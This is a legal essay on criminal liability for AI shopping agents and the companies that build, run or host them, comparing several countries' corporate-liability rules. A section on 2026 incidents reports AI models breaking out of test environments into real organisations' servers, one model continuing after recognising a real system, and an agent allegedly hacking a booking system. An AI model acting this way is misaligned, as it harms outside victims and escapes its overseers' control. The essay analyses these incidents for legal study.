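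A developer can share the blame if it sells its agent as a way of evading the law. Vincent Ramos ran Phantom Secure, a Canadian firm that sold modified phones with encrypted messaging. He told undercover officers posing as drug traffickers that the firm had made the phones for drug trafficking. He pleaded guilty to a racketeering conspiracy that included helping to distribute drugs, and in 2019 a federal judge sentenced him to nine years. Prosecutors did not need to show that he knew about particular shipments. A developer that advertised an agent for getting pills past customs would be in much the same position, because its income would depend on the purchases succeeding.

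Sellers seldom advertise an illegal purpose, so prosecutors would usually have to infer it from the product. An agent that accesses drug markets, splits orders to avoid customs checks and deletes its own records would be strong evidence of that purpose. An agent that never refuses anything would be much weaker evidence, since some customers want unrestricted software for lawful reasons. *Smith & Wesson* supports this view, because the Court refused to infer an intent to help criminals from products that criminals liked.

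The hardest case is a developer that ships its agent unchanged after learning from tests or logs that the agent buys illegal goods. Suppose that when users ask for the cheapest sleeping tablets, the agent goes to an unlicensed pharmacy 3% of the time. The developer knows more than any of its customers and could fix the fault more easily than they could avoid it, but it gains little from the illegal orders and may well regret them. Under the federal test this is indifference, and the New York offence does not apply because the customers intend no crime. The federal rule against "willfully" causing an offence does not require a guilty customer, but a developer that would rather the agent bought elsewhere has not willed the purchase.

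The answer could change if the staff had traced most of the orders to one pharmacy, received complaints about it, and left it available because it paid commission. The case would then start to look like *Direct Sales*, because the developer would know about a particular criminal seller and be making money from its sales. Section 841(h) would also be easier to apply, because the developer would knowingly be bringing customers to an unlawful pharmacy. The same log can therefore be much stronger evidence once someone has identified the seller than when it contains only an error rate. This gives developers an incentive not to look closely, although deliberately not looking may itself amount to wilful blindness.

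### The model intrusions of 2026

No court has tried a developer over a shopping agent's illegal purchases. The closest real cases began to come to light on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other developers then checked their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation, and three organisations were affected in total. Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that Meta said a model had hacked another company after a "misconfiguration" during testing, and that Google made a similar disclosure.

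Anthropic's account shows why state of mind matters so much here. The company had told its models to break into a fictional computer, and the instructions stated that the test was a simulation without internet access. That statement was wrong because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment, which neither noticed until the review. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system and carried on, while a newer research model stopped when it realised this. Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations three days later. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

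The companies in these cases were running their own models, so they were both developers and deployers. Unlike in most cases involving shopping agents, there was no customer between the developer and the act. The day after the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's assistant a tool, Mike Masnick pointed out on Techdirt that the ruling leaves a court to find the person behind the access. Here the obvious candidate is the company running the test.

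Lawyers doubted that charges would follow, mainly because the federal hacking statute requires intentional access. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that nothing indicated the companies had directed their agents into another network, and that an agent's own intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Masnick adds that no human decided to break in, and that the Morris worm did far more damage. The difference in intent seems more important to me than the damage, since Robert Morris meant his program to enter computers he had no right to enter, though he did not mean to crash them. The statute's provision on reckless damage also requires intentional access.

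Not everyone thought the companies were safe from prosecution. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents", and that it would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to the owner of a tiger who leaves its cage unlocked. The comparison supports a finding of negligence or recklessness, but not intent. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested at a Senate hearing that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude all of these companies.

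Later disclosures made it harder for OpenAI to claim it was surprised. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding site RubyGems in May. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that another agent got into an Australian government statistics site in June. If employees knew of those episodes before the July tests, prosecutors could argue that the employees consciously took a risk, but would still lack evidence that anyone wanted the models to enter Hugging Face's servers.

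Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it first noticed the activity but chose not to sue, according to the legal news site Above the Law. By late September the FBI had announced no investigation. The cases that followed were civil. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a first one at the end of that month, and on 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company misled the public and is a public nuisance, and he wants a judge to order changes and take its profits from the risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

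California's complaint against OpenAI is much like a charge against a developer that releases a product it knows is dangerous. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports an allegation that agents escaped containment more than 80 times. These allegations have not yet gone to trial. A state can bring a public nuisance claim without alleging that the company wanted anyone hacked.

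The comparison with shopping agents is limited because, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out, none of the early incidents happened in ordinary commercial use and the tests ran with reduced safeguards. A small Australian case may be more instructive. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. He and the developer were separate parties, and apparently neither had asked for a hack. His position is much like that of the deployer in the dormitory purchase, but a developer could now hardly call the agent's behaviour unforeseeable.

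Prosecutors may also never see the evidence they need. *Media Monitor* reports that AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only very serious incidents, such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A developer whose logs recorded hundreds of illegal parcels would not have to report them under these laws.

### Executive Order 14409

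Seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", or who uses AI during such access to further another crime. It lists the federal statutes on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, along with all other applicable criminal laws. In *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, the law firm Linklaters notes that the section creates no new offences.

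An ordinary illegal purchase falls outside this wording. An agent that opens an account on a drug market and pays for ecstasy has not entered a computer unlawfully, since the market is open to customers. Section 4 would apply if the agent used a stolen login to order from a hospital's supplier, or broke into a pharmacy's records to create a fake prescription. Even then, the section is aimed at the person who "utilizes" AI, which describes a deployer more naturally than a developer. Prosecutors can still charge drug purchases under existing law, but the order gives them no special reason to.

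The rest of the order also does little about purchasing agents. It sets up a voluntary scheme for assessing the hacking abilities of advanced models, and provides that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing of new models. A developer could take full part in the scheme without testing what its agent buys.

### Running a drug market

The rules that protect general suppliers do not protect operators of dedicated drug markets. In May 2026 a federal judge in St. Louis sentenced Alan Bill, a Slovak, to 200 months in prison for his part in Kingdom Market. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Missouri, in *Slovakian Administrator of Darknet Market that Sold Drugs and Stolen Personal Information* (2026), describes hundreds of vendors offering drugs, forged documents, stolen financial data and malware. Bill pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute controlled substances. He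 admitted providing or arranging web administration, receiving cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to the market, and helping to create its pages on public forums, none of which involved handling drugs. He tried to minimise his role at a hearing, but the judge found that he had been a leader or organiser and had known what the vendors were selling.

Bill's liability did not depend on whether a buyer was a person or a program, because his agreement with the vendors covered sales to anyone. The market's servers recorded more than 1,500 heroin sales, and if an agent like the Random Darknet Shopper had placed one of those orders, the sale would have counted towards the conspiracy like any other.

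In August 2026, German prosecutors charged the alleged founder of Archetyp Market, a 31-year-old German whom they have not named. CP24's *Germany charges alleged founder of major drug platform* (2026) reports their estimate that the market handled 2.3 million orders worth €330 million between November 2022 and June 2025, with about five per cent going to the operator. A commission on every sale is evidence that an operator has an interest in the sales succeeding. The victim's relatives in *Taamneh* lacked that kind of evidence.

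Since October 2021, section 127 of Germany's criminal code has also punished anyone who runs an online trading platform whose purpose is to enable or promote certain crimes, including drug offences. The maximum sentence is usually five years, or ten for those who do it commercially. Legislators were worried about fully automated markets, where an operator may know nothing about any particular sale, so the offence depends on the purpose of the platform as a whole. It probably does not cover someone who sells an agent for shopping on drug markets, because the statute defines a platform as a place where people can offer or exchange things, and the agent only buys them. The agent's seller would be liable, if at all, as an accomplice.

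### General marketplaces and notice

A general marketplace has millions of listings, and its staff have never seen most of them, so an occasional illegal one is weak evidence of what the operator intended. Prosecutors therefore need evidence that particular employees knew about particular sellers, and they usually get it from warnings the company received.

Google knew from about 2003 that some Canadian pharmacies advertising with it were shipping prescription drugs into the United States illegally, and its staff helped several of them improve their advertisements. In 2011 it forfeited $500 million in an agreement that spared it prosecution. Like the companies in *Taamneh*, Google sold advertising to everyone, but its employees had given these customers extra help while knowing what they sold.

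Prosecutors did less well against FedEx. They alleged that officials had warned the company about online pharmacies for years, and that its drivers had reported customers stopping their trucks to demand pills. FedEx replied that it had repeatedly asked the government for a list of the illegal pharmacies and had never received one. Prosecutors dropped the case a few days into the 2016 trial. A carrier cannot work out which parcels to refuse from a warning that some customers are criminals, and an operator that receives agent orders has the same problem. But if a notice names a seller, the marketplace can remove that seller the same day, and its later sales are much harder to explain.

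Agents could make it easier to prove what a marketplace knew. If an agent identifies itself and submits the user's instructions with the order, the marketplace may have a record that the buyer wanted herbal tablets when the seller sent zolpidem. Orders placed through ordinary shop pages leave no such record, and even a detailed record proves little about the marketplace's intent if nobody reads it.

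Section 230 of the Communications Act gives American marketplaces further protection. It says that an online service may not be treated as the publisher of information that someone else supplied, such as a seller's listing. The statute makes an express exception for federal criminal prosecutions, but not for federal civil suits. In 2024 a federal judge in Brooklyn dismissed a Justice Department suit against eBay over sales of illegal pesticides and devices that disable emission controls, partly because Section 230 protected the company.

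State prosecutors are in a weaker position because the section overrides conflicting state laws. In 2016 a Sacramento judge dismissed state pimping charges against the operators of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, on this ground. Two years later Backpage's chief executive pleaded guilty to federal conspiracy. New York's facilitation offence would therefore be of little use against a marketplace if the case depended on the marketplace having displayed a seller's listing.

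Section 230 would help the developer of a purchasing agent less than it would help a marketplace, because choosing a seller and sending it money is not publishing someone else's words. A developer could invoke it if a prosecutor objected only to the agent showing the user a pharmacy's advertisement, but the argument would be much harder to make once the agent had placed the order.

Payment companies are even further from the crime, since under the AP2 standard they may see the amount and the payee but not the goods. Money-laundering charges are also easier to defend against when a customer pays from wages, because the usual offence concerns money that already comes from a crime. But money that has reached the dealer's account is the proceeds of drug sales, and a payment firm that keeps moving it after learning where it came from can commit a crime, whether the customers were people or agents.

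### Payments without an operator

Some purchases involve no payment company. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that cryptocurrency gives agents abilities they would not have with ordinary money. A bank can refuse a payment or freeze an account, and a court can order it to. With a currency such as bitcoin, nobody can halt or reverse a payment unless they control most of the computers that run the network. The remaining controls are at the exchanges where people swap ordinary money for cryptocurrency and in wallets that a company holds for its customers. Marino and Juels add that users can avoid these controls by choosing an exchange that checks identities badly.

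Their account is too sweeping for some of the currencies agents are likely to use. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the dollar, can and do freeze balances. A payment in these tokens therefore does have an operator behind it, though one that knows nothing about the goods. The account is accurate for bitcoin, which the Random Darknet Shopper used, and for Monero, which Archetyp's customers used.

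The computers that process bitcoin payments handle every transaction the same way, and their owners don't know what any payment is for, so they are about as blameless as the operators of a telephone exchange. Prosecutors have focused instead on people who build services on top of such networks. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Tornado Cash mixes deposits so that nobody can trace who paid whom. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. A federal appeals court had already ruled that the Treasury could not impose sanctions on the service's unchangeable programs, because nobody owned them. The government could still prosecute Storm, even though neither he nor anyone else could switch the programs off.

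Such programs, called smart contracts, may also take over part of a drug market's work. Kingdom Market and its competitors connected strangers who had no reason to trust one another, and such markets commonly hold the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Marino and Juels explain that a smart contract can release payment once the seller has delivered, without a trusted intermediary. This works best for digital goods, such as a scanned passport, because a program can check that a file has arrived. It cannot check whether a parcel contains ecstasy, so somebody still has to report the delivery, and sellers of physical drugs will probably still need a market run by people.

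The agent itself may be just as hard to stop. Marino and Juels describe projects that run agents on decentralised networks, where no single company can shut them down. If such an agent bought ecstasy with bitcoin, no payment company could have refused the order, and the deployer could not prevent the next one. He could be blamed for starting the agent, though not for failing to switch it off, and a jury would probably treat his choice of an agent that nobody could stop as evidence that he knew it might buy something illegal.

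## When the company itself can be convicted

When a company runs the agent, prosecutors may also be able to charge the company, because the law treats it as a person that can commit crimes and pay fines. A company has no mind, so each legal system needs a rule for deciding whose state of mind counts as the company's. Most of these rules date from a time when only people bought things on a company's behalf.

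Suppose a hotel group uses an agent to restock its lobby shops, and a manager asks it for cheap sleep aids. The agent orders 2,000 packets of zolpidem, the same drug as in the cheap-medicine purchase, from an unlicensed foreign pharmacy. The pharmacy's page listed the tablets as prescription-only. The agent's log contains a copy of that page, but no employee has read it. Warehouse staff see a brand name they don't recognise and send the packets to the shops.

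If the agent is a tool, the order is the group's own act. The 2,000 packets in a warehouse look like possession with intent to supply. But most drug offences require a guilty mind, and no employee had one, so the question is whether the group can have one anyway.

### American law borrows an employee's guilt

American federal courts apply *respondeat superior*, the rule that a company is liable for crimes its employees commit within their work and partly for its benefit. The Supreme Court approved the rule for criminal cases in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad's traffic managers had broken a federal statute by secretly refunding part of the published freight rate to sugar shippers. The railroad argued that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders, but the Court saw every reason to punish a company for "the knowledge and intent of its agents",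 meaning human agents.

The rule applies even when an employee disobeys the company. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction for joining an illegal boycott of suppliers. A human buyer at its hotel in Portland, Oregon, had threatened to stop dealing with a supplier that would not help pay for a campaign to attract conventions to the city. Company policy forbade this, and his managers had twice told him to stay out of the boycott. If a buyer like him had knowingly ordered the zolpidem, the hotel group would be guilty even if he had ignored its instructions.

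When software replaces the human buyer, the group is probably not guilty of the drug offence, because no employee has knowledge that can count as the group's. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, considers whether a court could rely on the programmers' state of mind instead. He describes online poster sellers who programmed their pricing software to match one another's prices. The Justice Department could charge them easily because they had meant the software to collude. But programmers often work for a different company from the one using the software, and large teams write it, so it may not be possible to trace the fault to any one programmer. Software that learns can also misbehave when everyone involved is innocent.

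In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed the jury to combine what several employees knew in a case where a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. Under this approach, the hotel group might know it had a controlled drug if a warehouse worker had read "zolpidem" on the box and a company lawyer knew that zolpidem was controlled. Diamantis notes that few courts outside that circuit have followed the decision. It wouldn't help prosecutors here anyway, because the important fact is in a log that no employee has read.

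### British law looks to senior people

For decades a large British company was much harder to convict than an American one. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), staff at a Tesco shop in Northwich ran out of washing powder packs advertised at a reduced price and put full-price ones on the shelf, and the manager failed to notice. Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the company had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the shop manager was another person, because only the board and a few senior officers were the company's "directing mind and will".

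This test works well for a corner shop whose owner is its only director. *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality* (Bant and Faugno, 2024) points out that it fails for large companies, which can do the most harm and whose knowledge is scattered across many departments. It also rewards a board for not finding out what its staff are doing.

Parliament has since widened the group of people whose guilt can make a company guilty. From 26 December 2023, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act made a company guilty of fraud, bribery and similar offences if a senior manager committed them while acting within their authority. This rule did not cover drug offences. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* reports that the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, extends the rule to every offence. The extension,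 section 250, came into force on 29 June 2026 and, according to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers only offences committed on or after that date. The older directing-mind test still applies alongside it.

A senior manager plays a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it, whatever their job title. According to Mondaq, prosecutors need not show that the company authorised the crime or knew about it, so long as the act was of a type that such a manager would ordinarily carry out. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) points out that good compliance is not a defence, and that the company can be guilty even when it was the victim of the manager's crime.

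These rules don't make the hotel group liable, because no senior manager committed an offence. An agent that chose every supplier might influence the business as much as a purchasing director does, but the 2023 Act defined a senior manager as an individual, which excludes software. The result could change if the purchasing director controlled the warehouse stock and had seen a customs letter about the pharmacy. Guilt under British drug law can depend on whether a possessor had reason to suspect, so prosecutors could argue that she was guilty of possession and that the group was therefore guilty too.

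The group would also lose its protection as soon as a lobby shop sold a packet. In *Pharmaceutical Society v Storkwain* (1986), the House of Lords held that a pharmacy company had committed an offence by supplying medicines on forged prescriptions, although nobody there knew they were forged. The offence required no guilty mind, so it did not matter whose mind counted as the company's.

### Switzerland and the untraceable culprit

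Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code seems at first to fit the hotel group better. Under its first paragraph, a company is guilty of an offence committed in the course of its business if poor organisation makes it impossible to attribute the offence to a particular person. The maximum fine is 5 million francs. Criminal lawyers have long worried about companies in which too many people contribute to each decision. Sachoulidou's *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* describes this as one of the main arguments for punishing companies. She thinks AI adds a different problem, because its behaviour may surprise even its designers.

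That difference matters because Article 102 applies only if somebody has committed an offence. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court applied this requirement in 2016, in a case about a customer who had withdrawn 4.6 million francs in cash from a post office. Swiss Post was prosecuted under the article's second paragraph, which makes a company liable for money laundering and a few other crimes if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them, whether or not any individual can be punished. The court upheld Swiss Post's acquittal because the prosecutor had not shown that anyone working there had met all the elements of money laundering, including the required state of mind.

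Article 102 therefore helps when someone is guilty but prosecutors cannot identify them. Suppose an employee who knew what the pharmacy sold had added it to the agent's approved suppliers, using a login that thirty people shared. The hotel group could be convicted because the shared login is poor organisation. If instead the agent found the pharmacy by itself and nobody foresaw anything like it, nobody committed a narcotics offence, so there is no offence to attribute to the company under Article 102.

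Swiss law narrows this gap in two ways. First, an unidentified employee need only have had conditional intent, which means thinking the agent might buy controlled drugs and accepting that. Second, Swiss medicines law punishes negligent imports, which the narcotics statute does not. If the careless employee could not be found because nobody had recorded who configured the agent, a prosecutor could charge the group with the medicines offence.

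### Australia's corporate culture test

Australia's federal Criminal Code comes closest to basing the hotel group's guilt on what kind of company it is. Under section 12.3, a company is taken to have intention, knowledge or recklessness if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Prosecutors can prove this by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code defines culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice within the company, or within the part of it where the activity took place.

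A prosecutor would look at how the group ran its purchasing. If staff had set the agent to buy at the lowest price from any seller, had no rule about medicines and ignored customers' complaints about earlier products, the jury might find that the group tolerated illegal purchases. If the agent had strict rules and someone reviewed its orders each week, the jury probably would not. An employee, agent or officer must still have carried out the physical part of the offence, and the drafters of that rule had people in mind. The warehouse staff who received and distributed the packets would meet this requirement for possession, but it is less clear who would meet it for the import.

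Nobody knows how well this works in court. The culture provisions date from the 1990s, but Bant and Faugno report that no court had decided a case on them by January 2024. The one prosecution that went to trial on them ended before the jury could consider it, partly because the provisions do not mention dishonesty, which the offence required. Regulators have found the concept of corporate culture more useful in setting penalties and deciding whether a casino operator deserves its licence.

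In 2020 the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended keeping the culture test as one of two options, but without the part about failing to maintain a culture of compliance. It thought prosecutors should not have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular culture did not exist. The dropped part fits the hotel group best, since the group had no attitude towards unlicensed pharmacies. The Commission's other option would make a company responsible for the state of mind of whoever carried out the act, with a defence of reasonable precautions, so it would again require a guilty human.

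The four systems diverge when some employee did know. The table shows the likely result for the group on a charge of possessing the drug to supply it:

| Who knew about the zolpidem | United States (federal) | Britain | Switzerland | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty only if its culture tolerated such purchases |
| A warehouse worker, who sent it to the shops anyway | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty, as the worker can be charged | Depends on its culture |
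| The purchasing director, who let the orders continue | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty, as the director can be charged | Guilty |
| An employee whom nobody can identify | Guilty | Guilty only if prosecutors prove it was a senior manager | Guilty, if poor organisation is the reason | Depends on its culture |

The Swiss column is based on the assumption that the ordinary first paragraph applies, since drug offences are not on the list in the second. Under that paragraph, the result is almost the opposite of the British one. A Swiss group avoids conviction if its records are good enough for prosecutors to identify the individual responsible, whereas a British group is most at risk when its records lead to a director.

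### Failing to prevent a crime

British legislators have also created offences that do not require the company to have a guilty mind, starting with bribery in 2010 and the facilitation of tax evasion in 2017. The offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since 1 September 2025, applies to large organisations, those that meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. The organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits one of the listed frauds to benefit it or its clients, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or could not reasonably have been expected to have any.

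The offence is much wider than section 250 because the person who commits the fraud can be quite junior. The company gets a defence in exchange, but juries do not always accept such defences. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about thirty staff, despite its argument that a company of its size working from an open-plan office did not need elaborate rules against bribery.

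The offence of failing to prevent fraud would not apply to the hotel group, because buying illegal drugs is not one of the listed frauds. Even if the agent had given the pharmacy's supplier false information about holding a licence, there would be no fraud for the group to have prevented, because the software is not a person and nobody else was dishonest. The group would therefore not need to rely on having reasonable procedures, although it could show that it had restricted the agent to licensed wholesalers, tested how the agent handled requests for medicines and required a person to approve any new supplier.

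### The officer who should have checked

An American executive can sometimes be convicted without knowing about an offence or taking part in it. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1971 federal inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. They warned Park by letter, but found more evidence of rodents when they returned. Acme pleaded guilty to holding contaminated food. A jury convicted Park too, and the judge fined him $250.

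The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under the federal food and drug statute, prosecutors had to prove that his position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. He could defend himself by showing that he was powerless to do so. Penalties have grown heavier since then. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for Jack and Peter DeCoster, an egg producer's owner and its chief operating officer, after their eggs caused a salmonella outbreak.

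The same statute covers prescription drugs, and a shop that sells zolpidem without a prescription commits a misdemeanour under it even if nobody there knows what the tablets are. So the hotel group, though innocent of knowing possession, would be guilty of this lesser offence once its shops started selling the tablets. Its president could also be guilty. He would find it hard to claim he was powerless if he could have restricted the agent to licensed wholesalers by changing one setting.

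*Park* is nevertheless of little use against most illegal purchases. Courts apply it to public health and welfare statutes that Congress wrote without requiring a guilty mind, whereas the ordinary drug statutes require knowledge. It also rests on the idea that anyone who runs a food business has accepted a duty to keep rats out of the warehouse. The risk that software will occasionally order the wrong thing is newer, and a jury might be more forgiving of an executive who had never heard of it.

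### Treating the software as part of the company's mind

Some scholars would let a court find the guilty mind in the company's software. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues for this in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He borrows the philosophical thesis that a person's mind includes outside aids that do part of its thinking, such as an address file or a calculator. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* quotes his conclusion that the law must sometimes treat companies "as if they 'know' information stored on their servers".

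Diamantis argues in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that when a company uses software in an employee's role, the law should treat the company as having the same mental state as one whose employees behaved the same way. At present a company faces less risk if software breaks the law than if an employee does, which he thinks encourages firms to automate before the technology is ready.

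In the hotel case, the agent does a buyer's job. A human buyer who ordered 2,000 packets after opening a page stating that a prescription was required would struggle to persuade a jury that he didn't know what he was buying. On Diamantis's approach, the group therefore knew too. If the seller had described the tablets as herbal, a human buyer would have been deceived and the group would be innocent. The comparison doesn't require a court to decide whether software has a mind. Gervais and Nay offer some support for it by arguing that courts have always used intent as a practical tool and have often imputed it to defendants, including companies.

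The comparison with a human buyer is less reliable than it looks. A person who reads a warning usually remembers it a minute later, but an agent can process the same warning and then order as though it had never appeared. The agent's log is therefore weaker evidence of anything like knowledge than proof that a person read the warning. To make the comparison, jurors would have to imagine a human buyer who forgot the warning almost immediately, which human buyers seldom do.

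A second difficulty is that *respondeat superior* can make a company guilty even when an employee disobeyed it. The Hilton company was guilty even though its buyer broke its rules. If software were treated like employees, as Diamantis wants, a hotel group that had told its agent never to buy medicines would be guilty if the agent bought some anyway. Diamantis accepts that the doctrine is a poor measure of a company's fault and hopes courts will adopt a better one.

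The theory would also treat a company more harshly than a household. If the householder in the cheap-medicine purchase doesn't know what is in her agent's unread log, it is hard to explain why a small company with one owner should be treated as knowing what is in its agent's log. The usual answer is that companies divide knowledge among their staff and could otherwise benefit from keeping it divided, but that answer is weak when the company is only one person.

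*Algorithms Acting Badly* addresses the earlier question of when software's conduct is the company's act. Diamantis would attribute the conduct to any company that has substantial control over the software and claims substantial benefits from it. The hotel group qualifies because it sets the goal, can switch the agent off and keeps the savings. The developer may also qualify, because it can retrain the agent and collects a fee for it. Diamantis concedes that several companies can meet the test at once and that applying the test would be expensive. He prefers it to strict liability, which he fears would discourage innovation, and to a fixed threshold, which companies would arrange their affairs to avoid.

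Diamantis has continued to revise the idea. *Employed Algorithms* proposes treating software that meets the control and benefit test as an employee, so that existing rules would apply to it directly. But his *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) lists criteria that any such liability model should satisfy and finds that most of the available ones fail. In *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), other researchers propose formal metrics that would give courts auditable evidence of what a company knows through its AI systems. Such a metric might show that the zolpidem warning was easy to retrieve from the hotel group's records, but a court would still have to decide whether the company therefore knew about it.

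### Reading intent from the company's systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues in *Catching the Corporate Conscience* that a company reveals its state of mind through its systems, policies and practices. She calls this approach systems intentionality. A company has no brain, so it can act purposefully only by setting up procedures. A court can examine all the procedures around the software and work out what they were for, without asking what any individual thought.

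The approach covers fully automated systems. Bant and Faugno argue that a system's settings, especially the defaults at legally sensitive points, can show what a company chose. They also treat missing steps as part of the design. Under this theory, once prosecutors prove that a system exists, the company is initially assumed to have intended the conduct the system produced, and it must offer evidence of a mistake.

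On these principles, a court would examine how the hotel group had set up its restocking. An agent told to find the lowest price, with no licence check and no one reading its reports, is part of a system that accepts whatever arrives. If it ran for a year and bought from several unlicensed pharmacies, the court could infer that the group was at least reckless. If the group had checked suppliers' licences and the pharmacy had used a forged one, the purchase would be a genuine error. The theory therefore separates careful companies from careless ones better than *respondeat superior* does, and a court applying it would give little weight to the fact that the agent had processed one warning.

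The Law Commission of England and Wales considered systems intentionality in 2022 and left it out of its options for immediate reform, though it thought the idea might suit particular offences later. Its main worry was how the idea would handle specific knowledge. It gave the example of a company whose head of customer relations knows that a debtor will default, whose finance director knows that the company cannot survive without the money, and whose chair announces in good faith that the company is sound. Combining what they know hardly shows that the company lied.

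Bant and Faugno answer that the separate facts count only if the people worked within one coordinated system. The result would be different if the company had arranged for bad news from the accounts department never to reach the board. This resolves the Commission's example, but the hotel case is harder. The agent and the warehouse clearly belong to one restocking system, but American drug law requires knowledge that these tablets were controlled, and an intention to buy cheap sleep aids doesn't amount to that knowledge.

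Bant and Faugno suggest that a company may show an intention to cause harm if it runs a long-term system that will inevitably cause significant harm on some occasions and leaves out proper checks. For the firm that expects about fifty illegal purchases among its agent's five million orders a year, much would depend on the meaning of "proper checks". If the error rate is as low as the firm can reasonably get it, it seems wrong to say that the firm intends those fifty purchases. If the firm declined a cheap filter that would have stopped forty of them, intention is easier to accept, though recklessness still describes the choice better.

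Members of Australia's High Court drew on systems intentionality with approval in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil case that the consumer regulator brought against a college. Inquiries into casino operators had already used it to judge whether the companies were fit to hold a licence. Neither kind of proceeding requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the Criminal Code's culture provisions went more than twenty years without a decided case, so Bant's more precise version may also take a long time to reach a jury. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) would instead use the software's observable behaviour as evidence about the people behind it.

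### Uber and the driver who wasn't driving

The best-known decision about charging a company over its software concerned a death in Tempe. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Its backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down at her phone.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving, and had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving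 truck division, had told executives by email that the test cars were damaged far too often.

The county where Herzberg died passed the case to Yavapai County because its own prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, cleared the company with little explanation. Arizona generally convicts a company of a felony only if its directors or a senior manager took part in the offence or recklessly tolerated it. The safety board published its conclusions eight months after Polk's decision. It blamed mainly Vasquez's inattention but also found that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed.

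Prosecutors in Herzberg's county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and was sentenced to probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash and never faced a criminal charge.

The outcome makes the case a weaker example of the gap Diamantis wants to close than he suggests. He uses it because no legally responsible person was driving, but there was a guilty employee, and she was at work for Uber's benefit. A court using the broad federal version of *respondeat superior* could therefore have attributed her offence to the company. Arizona's narrower rule and the prosecutor's judgment protected Uber more than any lack of a human culprit did.

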